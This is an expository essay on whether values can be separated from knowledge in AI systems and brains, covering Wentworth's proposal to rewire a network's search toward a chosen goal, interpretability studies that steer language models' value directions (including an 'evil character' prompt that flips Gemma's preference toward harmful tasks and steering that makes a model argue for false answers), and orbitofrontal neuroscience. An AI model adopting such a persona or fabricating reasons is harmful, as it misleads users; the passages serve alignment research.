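Millidge's account keeps a learned reward model alongside the world model. According to Byrnes, John Wentworth expects a single large learned structure that holds beliefs and desires implicitly. Byrnes and Wentworth disagree partly about where any division between beliefs and desires would come from. Byrnes expects programmers to write it into the source code of a brain-like AI, by giving each of his two learning algorithms its own structure to fill, whereas Wentworth expects it to come from training.

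Wentworth's own plan, in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), shows how someone might still control desires inside a single structure. He assumes that a capable AI will contain a general-purpose search process, which can look for ways to reach any goal it receives, and that the AI will have concepts similar to ours. An engineer with good enough tools for reading the network would find the concept to aim for, such as "what the user intends", find the search process, and rewire it to target that concept.

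In this picture, a desire is whatever the search is currently aiming at. The target is one of the concepts the AI uses to understand the world, so it isn't stored separately from the AI's knowledge. An engineer could still control it separately by keeping the search on its target while the AI kept learning. Wentworth expects that engineers would have to reset the target regularly during training, and he warns that the target may break down if the AI's concepts change too much.

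Commenters on his proposal doubted that knowledge and goals can be separated so easily. One gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with rules of thumb for judging which moves are likely to win. If someone asked it to keep as many pawns as possible instead, those rules and its tables of solved endgames would be useless, because they contain knowledge of how to win rather than of chess in general. Elsewhere in the discussion, Wentworth argued that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance to the destination is a helpful guide whatever the destination is.

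Another commenter asked whether we could retarget an adult human, given the ability to read and edit the brain. Wentworth thought we basically could, because people retarget themselves all the time. As examples, he listed tasks a colleague had taken on at work, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. He added that most people spend most of their time running on cached answers, and that someone with a hardwired target would be very unlike a normal person.

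An experiment on an artificial learner could distinguish the two pictures. Suppose an agent with a built-in critic has spent years looking for food in a maze, and the critic is then edited to score water highly and food at zero. If desires sit in the critic, the agent should immediately start planning to get water, using everything it knows about the maze. If training has also built a search for food into the world model, the agent should keep producing plans that lead to food, even though its critic now scores them badly. In Byrnes's picture, the edit should leave the agent's forecasts of where each corridor leads as accurate as before. If every edit that changed what the agent sought also damaged its forecasts, that would favour a single structure that mixes values and knowledge.

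### Preferences written as expectations

Active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, goes further and describes wanting itself as a kind of expecting. An agent in this theory chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy, G:

G(π) = D[Q(o|π) ‖ P(o|C)] + E[H(P(o|s))]

Here π is a plan, o is an observation and s is a hidden state of the world. Q(o|π) is the probability of each observation if the agent follows the plan, according to its world model. P(o|C) is a prior expectation about what the agent will observe, and C stands for the agent's preferences.

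The first term is the risk. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ Q ln(Q/P), which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they differ more. A plan is risky if it would probably lead to observations that the prior makes unlikely. The second term is the ambiguity. H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability, and E averages it over the states the agent expects to visit. A plan is ambiguous if it leads to states in which the agent couldn't predict what it would observe. Preferences enter this equation only through P(o|C), in the risk term.

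Suppose a hungry rat's prior assigns a probability of 0.9 to food and 0.1 to water. Its world model predicts food on the left, water on the right, and one or the other at random from a faulty dispenser in the middle.

| Plan | Predicted chance of food | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 1.20 |
| Right | 0 | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |

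The rat goes left. If it becomes thirsty and the prior switches to 0.1 for food and 0.9 for water, the figures for left and right swap, and the rat goes right.

Some supporters of active inference think it leaves no role for desire. Every term in its equation is a probability, so on their reading a rat goes left because it expects to find food and acts to make that expectation come true. Friston has presented the approach as a way to do without reward and value functions. The theory's account of movement strengthens the case for this view, because a single prediction acts as both a belief about the body and a command to move it. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm, and reflexes then move the arm until the sensations match.

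The reply is that the rat has two sets of expectations about food, one in its world model and one in its prior, and they can differ. If the rat has only ever found water on the right, its world model predicts water there with near certainty, while the prior still gives food a probability of 0.9. The risk measures this difference. If the two distributions were always the same, every plan would have zero risk and preferences could not affect the choice. The two also differ in direction of fit, since the rat revises its world model to match the world but changes its situation to match the prior.

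Preferences also have to be updated differently from ordinary beliefs. Suppose the rat's preference prior rests on a count of nine meals and one drink of water, and the rat updates that count as it would any other belief. After 90 days with one drink a day and no food, the count is 9 to 91 and the prior for food is 0.09. The rat would now prefer water because it had gone hungry for so long. Modellers usually avoid this by setting the preference prior by hand and not updating it from experience.

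Taking logarithms turns the prior back into an ordinary table of utilities. The first toy agent's table gave food 1 and water 0.1. Priors of 0.71 for food and 0.29 for water contain the same information, because their logarithms also differ by 0.9. Writing desires as probabilities changes the notation, but an engineer could still freeze the numbers in P(o|C) while the world model kept learning.

That works best when preferences concern fixed observations, such as the taste of food. Some versions of the theory attach preferences to hidden states instead. A brain-like learner has to learn what those states are, so freezing the prior would keep its preferences no more stable than freezing a readout would. The reply is also less convincing for movement. If the same synapses predict a raised arm on one occasion and trigger it on another, there may be no separate set of preference parameters. The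 equation for G doesn't specify how a brain stores any of its terms.

### Value directions in language models

Researchers can use language models to see what a single network can contain. Designers may use a critic to train a chatbot's network, but the network has no built-in critic when it answers a question. Several groups have still searched such networks for signs of value.

At each layer, the network's activity is a list of thousands of numbers. Researchers look for weights that turn this list into a score. This scorer is much like the linear critic, V = w·φ, except that researchers attach it after training. The weights define a direction. To test whether the network uses that direction, researchers add a multiple of it to the activity and see whether the output changes, a method called steering.

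The clearest example comes from Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks, and inferred each task's utility from the choices. Using 4,000 tasks, they fitted a direction in each model's activations to predict utility. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the utilities inferred from choices at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. In Gemma, they then added the direction to the activations on one task's words and subtracted it from those on the other's. As they varied the steering from strongly negative to strongly positive, the chance that Gemma chose the first task rose from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction had no effect.

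The scores along this direction can change without any learning. By default, harmless tasks scored 4.52 points higher than harmful ones in Gemma. When a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, harmful tasks scored 1.15 points higher, even though its parameters were frozen throughout. Freezing parameters therefore doesn't keep a network's preferences constant if a few words of input can bring out different ones.

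An engineer also could not isolate the models' values by isolating this direction. Gilg and colleagues fitted it only to choices between tasks, but it also separated true statements from false ones in both models. Other directions, at right angles to it, also tracked preferences. They could not steer Qwen with the methods they tried. They claim to have found a direction that represents preferences, not the only one.

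In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) tested whether value and truth share a pathway. They reasoned that if separate pathways handled the two, steering one should hardly affect the other. They asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported 175 statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and found the direction along which its activity varied most. When the model then judged simple claims about alphabetical order, its activity along this direction had a correlation of 0.995 with its activity along a separately fitted truth direction.

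Steering along the value direction also changed the model's factual answers, and the model generated false reasons to support them. For example, it defended the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in alphabetical order by writing that i comes before h. By Lu and colleagues' test, value and truth are not separate in this network. But supporting a statement and judging it true are both forms of agreement, so the direction may represent agreement or disagreement, after other parts of the network have separately computed what is good and what is true.

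### Estimates of success

Other studies use "value" in the textbook sense of expected reward, which for a language model usually means the chance of getting something right. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a direction in Qwen3-8B that tracks whether the model's current strategy is likely to work. For example, the model's activity along this direction differed between correct and corrupted code, and steering it towards high value made the model less likely to correct itself.

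Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for individual neurons whose activity predicts whether a model will answer correctly. They used temporal-difference learning to train a small critic to make this prediction from the model's activity. The critic worked about as well when it read fewer than 1% of the neurons. They then set the most important 1% of neurons in one early layer of a 7-billion-parameter model to zero, and tested the model on reasoning and factual recall.

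| Test | Type | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

An estimate of the model's chance of answering correctly is a belief about its own abilities. It doesn't reveal what the model would choose to do, so removing it while leaving knowledge intact isn't the separation an engineer would want. Silencing the neurons may also have removed more than this estimate. When Xu and colleagues silenced neurons three layers later in the same way, accuracy on MATH500 fell to 1.2%, a surprising drop if the neurons only tracked how well the model was doing. They describe these interventions as preliminary and note that the neurons they chose may overlap with ones whose activity is unusually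 large.

### What prediction supplies and what reward adds

Two studies bear on the dispute between Millidge and Byrnes because they compare language models before and after training on rewards or preferences. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) trained models on a maze in which one neutral emoji brought a reward and another a punishment. According to *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), a philosopher's review of such work, they then compared the network's activity on runs that ended at each emoji and found two directions that were almost opposite. Steering the model along the punishment direction made it backtrack, refuse requests and report less confidence in its answers.

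The same steering had the same effects in models that had never seen the maze. Han and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had connected the emojis to an existing estimate of how well or badly the model was doing relative to its goals. These results don't show that learning to predict text is enough to create that estimate, because the main model had already been trained to follow instructions.

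A model may have such a signal without acting on it. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, had models write short passages about visiting two made-up places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They then ran the finished text through the model again, adding a pleasant or unpleasant direction only while it processed the passages about one zone. They then switched the steering off and asked the model to choose a zone. The words were identical in every condition, so the steering could affect the choice only through the intermediate results that the network had stored while reading. Five of the seven models favoured the steered zone more as the steering became more pleasant.

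For one of the five, OLMo-2-32B, they could repeat the experiment on versions from different stages of training. The effect was nearly absent in the base model, which had learned only to predict text, and still small after training on example answers. It emerged mainly when the model was trained on pairs of better and worse answers. This is only one family of models, but the result fits the idea that prediction provides a representation of good and bad, and training on preferences connects it to choice. This is close to Millidge's route through a reward model. The result fits less well with his other route, in which a concept guides action without reward.

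Williams doubts that studies like these have found the model's own pleasure or displeasure. A signal that rises in good situations might be a desire, a belief about what is valuable, or a belief about how some character feels. In one study that Williams reviews, the model used the same directions to represent the emotions of the assistant, the user and people in stories. Berg and Kaiser similarly found that steering affected the model's choice about as much when the passages described someone else's visit, and that it affected the model's guess about what a third person would choose just as much. The model seems to have learned that the zone was good rather than remembered enjoying itself there.

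An engineer who wanted to freeze the values of such a network could monitor a direction in its activity but could not switch off a separate component, because the weights that produce activity along that direction also serve other functions. In some of these models, those functions include distinguishing true from false.

Brains could still differ from language models. Language models learn from text by people who already have values, so they would need some representation of good and bad to predict that text, regardless of how the writers' brains store values. Animals have preferences without learning from text, and their hypothalamus and brainstem supply pain and hunger from birth. Finding a value direction in an animal's cortex would fit both Millidge's account and Byrnes's. In Byrnes's model, the cortex can sense valence much as it senses sounds and smells, so it can learn to predict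 valence even though the assessors that produce it are elsewhere.

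## Value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex and beyond

For two decades, the orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobe just behind the eyes, has been the leading candidate for a part of the cortex that computes values and does little else. If such a part existed, anyone who wanted to freeze an animal's values would know where to look. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex do respond to value, but so do neurons in most other regions tested, and researchers disagree about what any of these signals are for.

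### Monkeys choosing juice

In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported that some orbitofrontal neurons encode economic value. They let monkeys choose between two juices in varying amounts and used the choices to infer how much each monkey valued one juice relative to the other. For example, if a monkey is equally likely to choose one drop of grape juice or three drops of apple juice, one drop of grape is worth three drops of apple to that monkey. This put every offer on a single scale, and the researchers looked for neurons whose firing followed that scale.

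*Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022) describes three groups of neurons found in this work. Offer value cells respond to the value of one of the juices on offer, chosen value cells respond to the value of the juice the monkey takes, and chosen juice cells respond to which juice it takes. For example, a monkey might choose between one drop of grape juice and six drops of apple juice that are worth two drops of grape to it. The apple offer value cell signals 2 whichever juice the monkey takes, while the chosen value cell signals 2 if it takes the apple and 1 if it takes the grape.

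These are the inputs and outputs we would expect from a circuit that compares values. Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues also found many neurons that encode the difference in value between two options (*Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, 2019). Weak electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex disrupted monkeys' comparisons without altering the values of the offers.

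In *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021) argue that it is not, but they grant that the juice experiments were arguably the first to clearly separate economic value from sights and movements.

### What economists mean by value

Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv (2021) doubt that the brain normally uses economic values. In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, they define value as a single number for what an item is worth, on a scale that covers food, water and free time alike. The number has to measure how much better one item is than another, and it has to stay the same whatever the alternatives are.

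Economic value in Hayden and Niv's sense is narrower than what the critic computes. They mean the worth of a single item or event, which corresponds to r in the temporal-difference rule, and they set aside V, the forecast of all future reward. A brain could therefore lack economic values in this sense and still have a critic.

Economists infer values from choices, and most don't claim that people compute these values. Milton Friedman compared a decision-maker to a skilled billiards player, who makes shots as if they had mastered geometry. Some choices don't fit even this "as if" description. For example, if a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the value of A would have to be greater than itself.

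Hayden and Niv also question the example that launched the theory. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the player wins 2ⁿ⁻¹ dollars if that happens on toss n. Each possible n adds (1/2)ⁿ × 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 1/2 a dollar to the expected winnings, so the total is infinite, yet people won't pay even $10 to play. In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli explained this by proposing that each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. But to fit what people will pay, the worth of extra dollars has to fall so fast that the same rate of decline fails to predict their other choices, and rules of thumb predict the amounts better.

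### Why correlation with value is weak evidence

Many other variables rise and fall with value. A more valuable offer attracts more attention, makes an animal move more vigorously and surprises it more when it arrives. A neuron whose activity tracks any of these will also appear to track value, and experimenters can't control for all of them.

A neuron that encodes only the identity of the options can look like a value neuron. Suppose a neuron fires at a different rate for each of three juices, regardless of how much the monkey likes them. Its firing rates can rank the juices in six ways. One ranking matches the monkey's preferences and another reverses them, so a third of such neurons would seem to rise or fall steadily with value. Hayden and Niv point out that orbitofrontal recordings contain neurons whose firing rises with value, neurons whose firing falls with it, and many that show no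 steady relationship to value, as we would expect from a code for identity.

In other recordings, the response to an item depends on the alternatives. In an early experiment by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, neurons responded weakly to an item when it was paired with a better one and strongly when the same item was paired with a worse one. Such a signal reflects a completed comparison, so it doesn't show what the brain compared.

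These difficulties arise because experimenters measure value through preference. People can come to prefer an item just because something drew their attention to it, even though its value hasn't changed. To tell a value neuron from a preference neuron, we would have to find a case where value and preference differ, but we have no measure of value besides preference. Hayden and Niv call this the neuroeconomic relativity problem.

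Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons encode value on a common scale, they should respond to a new combination of two offers, each promising 0.1 ml of juice, as they do to a single offer of 0.2 ml. The test doesn't assume that twice as much juice is worth twice as much, because the total is the same in both cases. A code for the identity of familiar pictures would probably fail it. Hayden and Niv knew of no experiment that had used this test.

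### Choosing without values

People could choose without assigning each option an overall value. Someone looking for a flat might compare rents first, and look at size only if the rents are similar. Or they might compare the flats on each attribute and choose the one that is best on the most attributes. When people in experiments uncover information piece by piece, they tend to look at one attribute across all the options rather than everything about one option.

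An animal could also learn directly what to do. In the actor-critic scheme, the actor makes an action more likely when that action brings more reward than the critic predicted. Hayden and Niv imagine four actions that bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. After enough training, the actor's weights might be 0, 0, 1 and 0. The animal can choose an action using these weights, but nobody could infer from them that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

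An experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues fits this idea. People learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of another two brought punishments less often. When they then had to choose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to choose the punishing option, which had been the right choice in its own pair. Anyone who had learned the options' values would have chosen the rewarding one.

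If Hayden and Niv are right, freezing the critic isn't enough to keep an animal's choices stable. If the frozen critic predicts 4 drops and a new action brings 5, the error of 1 makes the actor more likely to repeat that action. The actor can keep learning from reward this way, so an engineer would have to freeze it too.

Recent recordings from monkeys support the idea that the brain compares options one attribute at a time. Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, gave two monkeys a choice between two drinks that differed in sweetness and in the chance of getting them. Separate coloured bars showed the two attributes of each drink. For some colours a taller bar meant a better drink, and for others it meant a worse one. The monkeys made more mistakes when the two sweetness bars, or the two probability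 bars, used opposite codes, but not when the two bars for a single drink did. We would expect this if they compared sweetness with sweetness and probability with probability.

In monkeys choosing between two drinks, about 10% of the 322 recorded orbitofrontal neurons at any moment encoded both attributes of the chosen drink together, as integrated value requires. Between 20% and 30% encoded just one attribute. When a monkey looked at a bar showing a drink's sweetness, neurons responded to that sweetness, and they responded less if the other drink was sweeter. These neurons still distinguish better from worse, but only by sweetness.

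### The defenders' reply

Defenders of economic value answer the charge of circularity by saying that neural recordings provide the missing second measure of value. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* (2022) argues that once a population of neurons reliably follows the values inferred from choices, researchers can use its activity to estimate values separately. They can then look for cases where the two estimates disagree and ask why. This gives researchers something new to test, but it doesn't show that the activity represents value rather than, say, attention, since researchers selected the neurons because they matched preferences.

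*A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) describes juice neurons whose responses don't depend on which alternative is on offer, which counters the objection that the neurons only make comparisons. Their responses do adapt to the range of amounts in a session. Suppose an offer value cell can fire up to 20 times a second. If offers go up to 4 drops, it adds 5 spikes a second for each drop, but if they go up to 10 drops, it adds only 2. An offer of 4 drops then produces 20 spikes a second in the first session and 8 in the second.

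A downstream circuit that did not correct for this adaptation would undervalue the juice in the second session. According to *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017), monkeys' preferences don't shift when the range changes, so something in the decision circuit must make the correction. This is the same problem the frozen readout has, but on a timescale of minutes. If the correction depends on changing synapses, freezing those synapses would distort the monkey's preferences whenever the range of offers changed.

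*The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) gives the fullest defence of the idea and replies to Hayden and Niv. Sripada points out that even an algorithm that learns actions directly has to add up rewards of different kinds, such as food and safety, to work out which actions to encourage. The agent therefore uses a common currency while learning, even if it never consults one when choosing. He also argues that a learned policy conveys some information about value, because it specifies which actions bring the most value.

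Sripada is right that these algorithms need a common scale for reward. But in this debate about freezing, that scale counts as part of the reward function, which is built in. It doesn't follow that the agent stores any values that an engineer could find and freeze. The four weights 0, 0, 1 and 0 came from rewards on a common scale but don't preserve that scale.

Sripada treats the common currency as an empirical claim that may hold in some areas of psychology and fail in others. *Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2026), a systematic review, lists unresolved controversies, including whether choice always requires an integrated value.

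### A map of the task

Geoffrey Schoenbaum, Niv and their colleagues think the orbitofrontal cortex mainly represents the structure of the task an animal is performing. Barack (2025), in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, gives the example of a pedestrian on the south side of a street. Crossing now leads to the north side with probability 0.6 and to hospital with probability 0.4, while waiting for the light leaves them where they are. This map of states, actions and probabilities is knowledge, and someone who didn't mind going to hospital could use the same map.

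Some states are hidden, meaning an animal can't identify them from what it sees or smells. In one imaging study, people judged the age of either a face or a house in overlaid pictures, and had to remember the previous picture to know which to judge next. Researchers could tell from orbitofrontal activity which of the task's 16 states a person was in.

Zhou and colleagues recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex while rats smelled 16 odours in four fixed sequences of six trials, which made 24 positions. Some trials brought a reward. One component of the neurons' combined activity mostly reflected whether the current trial would be rewarded, and the remaining components identified the rat's position in the sequence. In another experiment, rats went through two sequences with identical rewards at every position, and the neurons still distinguished the sequences, even where the odours were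 also the same. The orbitofrontal cortex therefore carries knowledge that isn't about value, and in the first experiment researchers could separate value from knowledge even though the same set of neurons carried both.

The map theory also has problems. Barack notes that other regions, including the hippocampus, represent task states too, so this can't be what distinguishes the orbitofrontal cortex. And monkeys with extensive orbitofrontal damage performed normally on a task with a hidden rule. They had to choose pictures from one group four times in a row to earn a reward, then choose once from another group before going back, with no cue for which stage they had reached.

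### Switching the region off

Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex did not disrupt the choices of rats that had practised choosing between kinds of food pellet. It should have done so if the region computes the values that animals use to choose. Schoenbaum's group first silenced the lateral part of the region. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, then silenced the medial part and also found no effect. The method was working, because it disrupted the same rats' behaviour in a different task that depends on that area.

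Zhou and colleagues report two exceptions. Silencing the lateral orbitofrontal cortex kept rats from adjusting their choices normally after they had eaten their fill of one pellet. It also impaired the rats the first time they chose between two familiar pellets they had never seen together. They conclude that the region works out how the pellets relate to each other, and that other regions can handle the choice once the rat has learned it.

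Other groups have found larger effects. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (2020) reports that silencing the lateral orbital area severely disrupted mice's choices between juices. In *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023), Gore, Hernandez and colleagues found that rats needed activity in both the ventrolateral orbitofrontal cortex and the dorsomedial striatum to make economic decisions. Zhou and colleagues suggest that some conflicting results come from animals with less practice, or from experiments that stimulated the region instead of silencing it. Stimulation can also disturb the areas a region connects to, so it is weaker evidence that an animal needs the region itself.

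Value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex may also serve learning rather than choice. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* (2022) used a multi-step task that separates how rats choose from how they learn. Recordings and brief optogenetic interventions indicated that the region's value signals supply expected reward to a learning process elsewhere in the brain, which then changes how the rat chooses. The signals don't appear to drive choices directly. This role is close to that of V(s) in the temporal-difference rule, and it would make the region part of a critic even if rats didn't need it to choose.

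Padoa-Schioppa has responded to such findings by arguing that the value of a good in a choice differs from value in a theory of learning, so evidence about one needn't count against the other. Someone who wants to freeze values would have to deal with both. In a practised rat, freezing only the orbitofrontal cortex would probably leave existing preferences in place, but other regions could still change them.

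### A network that turns attributes into values

The two theories could both be right if the region uses knowledge to produce values. In *Bridging across functional models*, Pessiglione and Daunizeau (2021) simulated a simple network that does this. An input layer represents an item's attributes, such as sweetness and healthiness. An integration layer combines them, and a neuron outside the region computes the item's value by adding up that layer's activity with positive and negative weights.

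This explains why researchers who look for attributes or task states find them, since they are the network's input, and why researchers who look for value find it too. The network also explains why some neurons become more active as value rises while others become less active. In human brain imaging, the region's total activity correlates only weakly with value, at about 0.05 to 0.1. When the simulated network matched this, between 49.8% and 65.6% of its neurons correlated positively with value, compared with 53.8% in a set of recordings from monkeys. Damaging a second version of the network, which could compare two items, produced inconsistent preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A), as in patients with orbitofrontal damage.

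This model is the linear critic with an extra layer. Knowledge and values share a region, but the synapses that recognise sweetness are different from those that give it value. If the brain works this way, it stores the two separately within a patch of cortex where an electrode would detect both. The model doesn't establish whether the brain does this, and it has no obvious mechanism for the comparisons between matching attributes that Perkins and Rich observed. *Prior cocaine use disrupts identification of hidden states* (2026), which takes the map view, still describes the region's role as recognising the structure of tasks.

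### Six odours and eleven regions

This assumes that the orbitofrontal cortex is special. Ottenheimer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A stable, distributed code for cue value in mouse cortex* by recording from 11 brain regions during the same task. Five were in the prefrontal cortex, and the others included motor and olfactory areas.

Five thirsty mice learned two sets of three odours. In each set, one odour always led to water, one led to it half the time, and one never did. The mice licked in anticipation, and they licked more for the better odours. Using two sets helped separate value from smell, because a neuron that only recognises a particular smell would not be expected to respond alike to the best odour in each set.

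The researchers recorded 5,332 neurons and worked out how much of each neuron's activity depended on the odours, the licking and the water. A neuron counted as encoding one of these if that factor alone explained at least 2% of the variation in its activity. By this standard, 24% of the neurons encoded only odours, 11% only licks and 16% both. The olfactory areas had the most odour neurons, and a motor area that controls licking had the most lick neurons.

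They then compared each odour neuron's responses with 153 possible patterns. Ninety of these cover every way a neuron could respond strongly to two odours, moderately to two and weakly to two. In the other 63, the neuron responds equally to some or all of the odours and doesn't respond to the rest. Only one pattern ranks the odours by value in both sets. It was the best fit for 14% of the odour neurons, compared with less than 1% if the neurons had been spread evenly across the patterns. Another 14% responded equally to all six odours, and 35% had patterns that resembled the value ranking without matching it.

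These value neurons were found in every region recorded, including the striatum. They were slightly more common in the prefrontal cortex than in the motor and olfactory areas. When the researchers used the same number of value neurons from each region, they could predict an odour's value about equally well from any of them. The responses of about 15% of the value neurons also depended on the outcomes of recent trials.

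Value neurons were only about 3% of all the neurons recorded, because the 14% figure is a share of the 24% that encoded only odours. The researchers picked out value neurons before comparing regions, so the similar predictions show that these neurons are equally informative wherever they are, but not that value makes up an equal share of each region's activity.

To see whether the codes last, the group imaged the prelimbic area, part of the prefrontal cortex, in eight other mice over several days. They tracked 371 neurons across three sessions with the first set of odours. From one session to the next, a typical neuron's activity resembled its own earlier activity more than it resembled the earlier activity of about 90% of the other neurons. A model of each neuron's responses in the third session predicted its activity in the first two about half as well as in the third. The journal's reviewers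 objected that this showed stable codes for odours and licks rather than for value. The group replied that five of the mice had smelled the second set of odours on a different day from the first, and that many neurons' responses followed the same ranking in both sets.

This result suggests that a frozen readout might keep working, even though there is evidence that neural codes drift. But it covers only three days, with the same odours each time, and the match was far from perfect.

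A more serious limit is that value varied only with the probability of water. The reward was always the same, and the mice were always thirsty. A neuron that responds half as strongly to the 50% odour could be encoding how much the mouse wants the water, which is a value, or how likely the water is, which is a belief. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to change how much the mouse wants water while keeping the probability of water the same. Also, no one interfered with the value neurons to test whether the mice depended on them.

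The reviewers raised a related concern that the odour neurons might simply reflect licking, which had been used to measure how much a mouse valued an odour. But the neurons responded in much the same way on trials where licking clearly differed, so they weren't simply movement neurons.

### Values that persist and values that leak

A value can be present in a region for a moment or for as long as the animal needs it. Hattori and Komiyama (2022), in *Context-dependent persistency as a coding mechanism*, looked at this difference in mice that chose between two water spouts. The chance of water from each spout changed every 60 to 80 trials without warning, so the mice had to keep track of which had been better lately. The researchers fitted a reinforcement learning model to the choices to estimate the value of each side on every trial, and looked for neurons that followed the difference:

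ΔQ = Q(left) − Q(right)

They found such neurons in all six cortical areas they examined, including areas that process touch and vision. The retrosplenial cortex, towards the back of the brain, had the most. There, the same neurons carried ΔQ in the same way throughout a trial and from one trial to the next. In the other areas, a neuron that followed ΔQ at one moment often stopped doing so a moment later. The code became more persistent with training in three of the four areas tested. In a simpler task, where mice only had to remember their last choice, the code for past choices was less persistent. In the group's earlier work, silencing the retrosplenial cortex had impaired value-based choices, so at least one of these signals seems to matter for those choices.

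An area for touch might carry value signals simply because they spread through the connections between cortical regions. Hattori and Komiyama tested this possibility by feeding recorded retrosplenial activity into a simulated network through several layers of unselective connections. These layers were not trained to do anything with value, but ΔQ still appeared in them. It appeared in fewer neurons and less persistently with each layer, much as it does in the areas that receive few direct connections from the retrosplenial cortex. Hattori and Komiyama present this spread as one possible mechanism and add that a region might still use the value signals it receives this way.

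Other recordings also show that value signals are widespread. *Memory consolidation from a reinforcement learning perspective* (2025) reviews evidence that value signals in part of the rat hippocampus, a region best known for memory and maps of space, are about as strong as those in the orbitofrontal cortex and striatum. In people, *Largely Intact But Less Reliable and Distributed Neural Representations of Subjective Value* (2025) divided the brain into 216 parts and found signals of how much a person valued an option in 86.6% of them, or 66.2% by a stricter statistical standard. By chance, about 5% would pass the looser standard and 0.1% the stricter one.

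The largest survey so far is *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025), for which 12 laboratories recorded 621,733 neurons in 279 brain areas in 139 mice. Responses to reward were widespread, and activity related to an upcoming movement appeared almost everywhere. Animals usually move towards what they value, so an apparent value signal in a new area may instead reflect an upcoming movement.

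Knowledge, like value, is represented widely across the brain. *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* (2025) used recordings from the same collaboration. In the task, a pattern appeared on one side of a screen, and the probability that it would appear on a given side switched between 0.2 and 0.8. The mice learned which side was currently more likely. That expectation, a belief rather than a value, showed up in at least 20% to 30% of regions, from the first visual relay to the motor cortex.

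### From "spread out" to "inseparable"

A signal can spread across many neurons and remain distinct from everything else they carry, so these maps don't show that values and knowledge are inseparable in the brain.

Suppose two neurons both respond to the value of an option, v, and to the strength of a belief that food is on the left, k. The first neuron's firing rate changes from its normal level by v + k, and the second's by v − k. If v is 4 and k is 1, the changes are 5 and 3. Each change mixes value and belief, but half their sum is always v and half their difference is always k. Value and belief therefore have separate directions in the neurons' joint activity.

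*Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* (Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues, 2020) identified separate directions in neural activity for value, choice and expected outcome in monkeys weighing costs against benefits. Hattori and Komiyama found a direction for ΔQ in each of their six areas, and a weighted sum of the remaining activity could not recover any information about ΔQ. Their method guarantees much of this result because it is designed to collect all such information into one direction. The existence of a direction is therefore modest evidence, and it matters more whether other parts of the brain use it.

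If value had its own direction, someone could change a value without changing a belief. Raising both neurons by 1 takes them from 5 and 3 to 6 and 4, so the value v becomes 5 and the belief k stays at 1. Freezing a value during learning is harder, because learning changes synapses. If a strengthened synapse raises only the first neuron, the pair fires at 6 and 3, which changes the value to 4.5 and the belief to 1.5. To keep the value fixed, every rise in one neuron would need an equal fall in the other. An engineer could impose that rule on an artificial network after finding the direction, but nobody can impose it on a brain.

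The direction in neural activity that represents value may also change with the situation. Elston and Wallis (2025), in *Context-dependent decision-making in the primate hippocampal–prefrontal circuit*, taught two monkeys that the same pictures were worth different amounts of reward in two situations, A and B, with a cue at the start of each trial to show which applied. In the orbitofrontal cortex, many neurons tracked value in only one of the situations. The direction for value in B lay at about 77 degrees to the direction in A, compared with 34 degrees in the hippocampus. An engineer who fixed a readout along the direction for A would therefore pick up only about 22% of a difference in value in B (the cosine of 77 degrees), compared with about 83% in the hippocampus. The values kept the same order and spacing along both directions, though, so a readout that took the situation into account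 could recover them.

Most value signals may also be copies. If one region computes values and broadcasts them, they will appear in 11 regions or 200, even though the synapses that store them are all in one place. Hattori and Komiyama's simulation shows that this requires little. The dopamine experiment by Pan-Vazquez and colleagues is also consistent with this explanation, since stimulating one small group of midbrain neurons was enough to produce value signals across much of the striatum. If most value signals are copies, the maps would be almost no help in finding where values are stored, and Byrnes's assessors in the striatum could be the source of value signals throughout the cortex.

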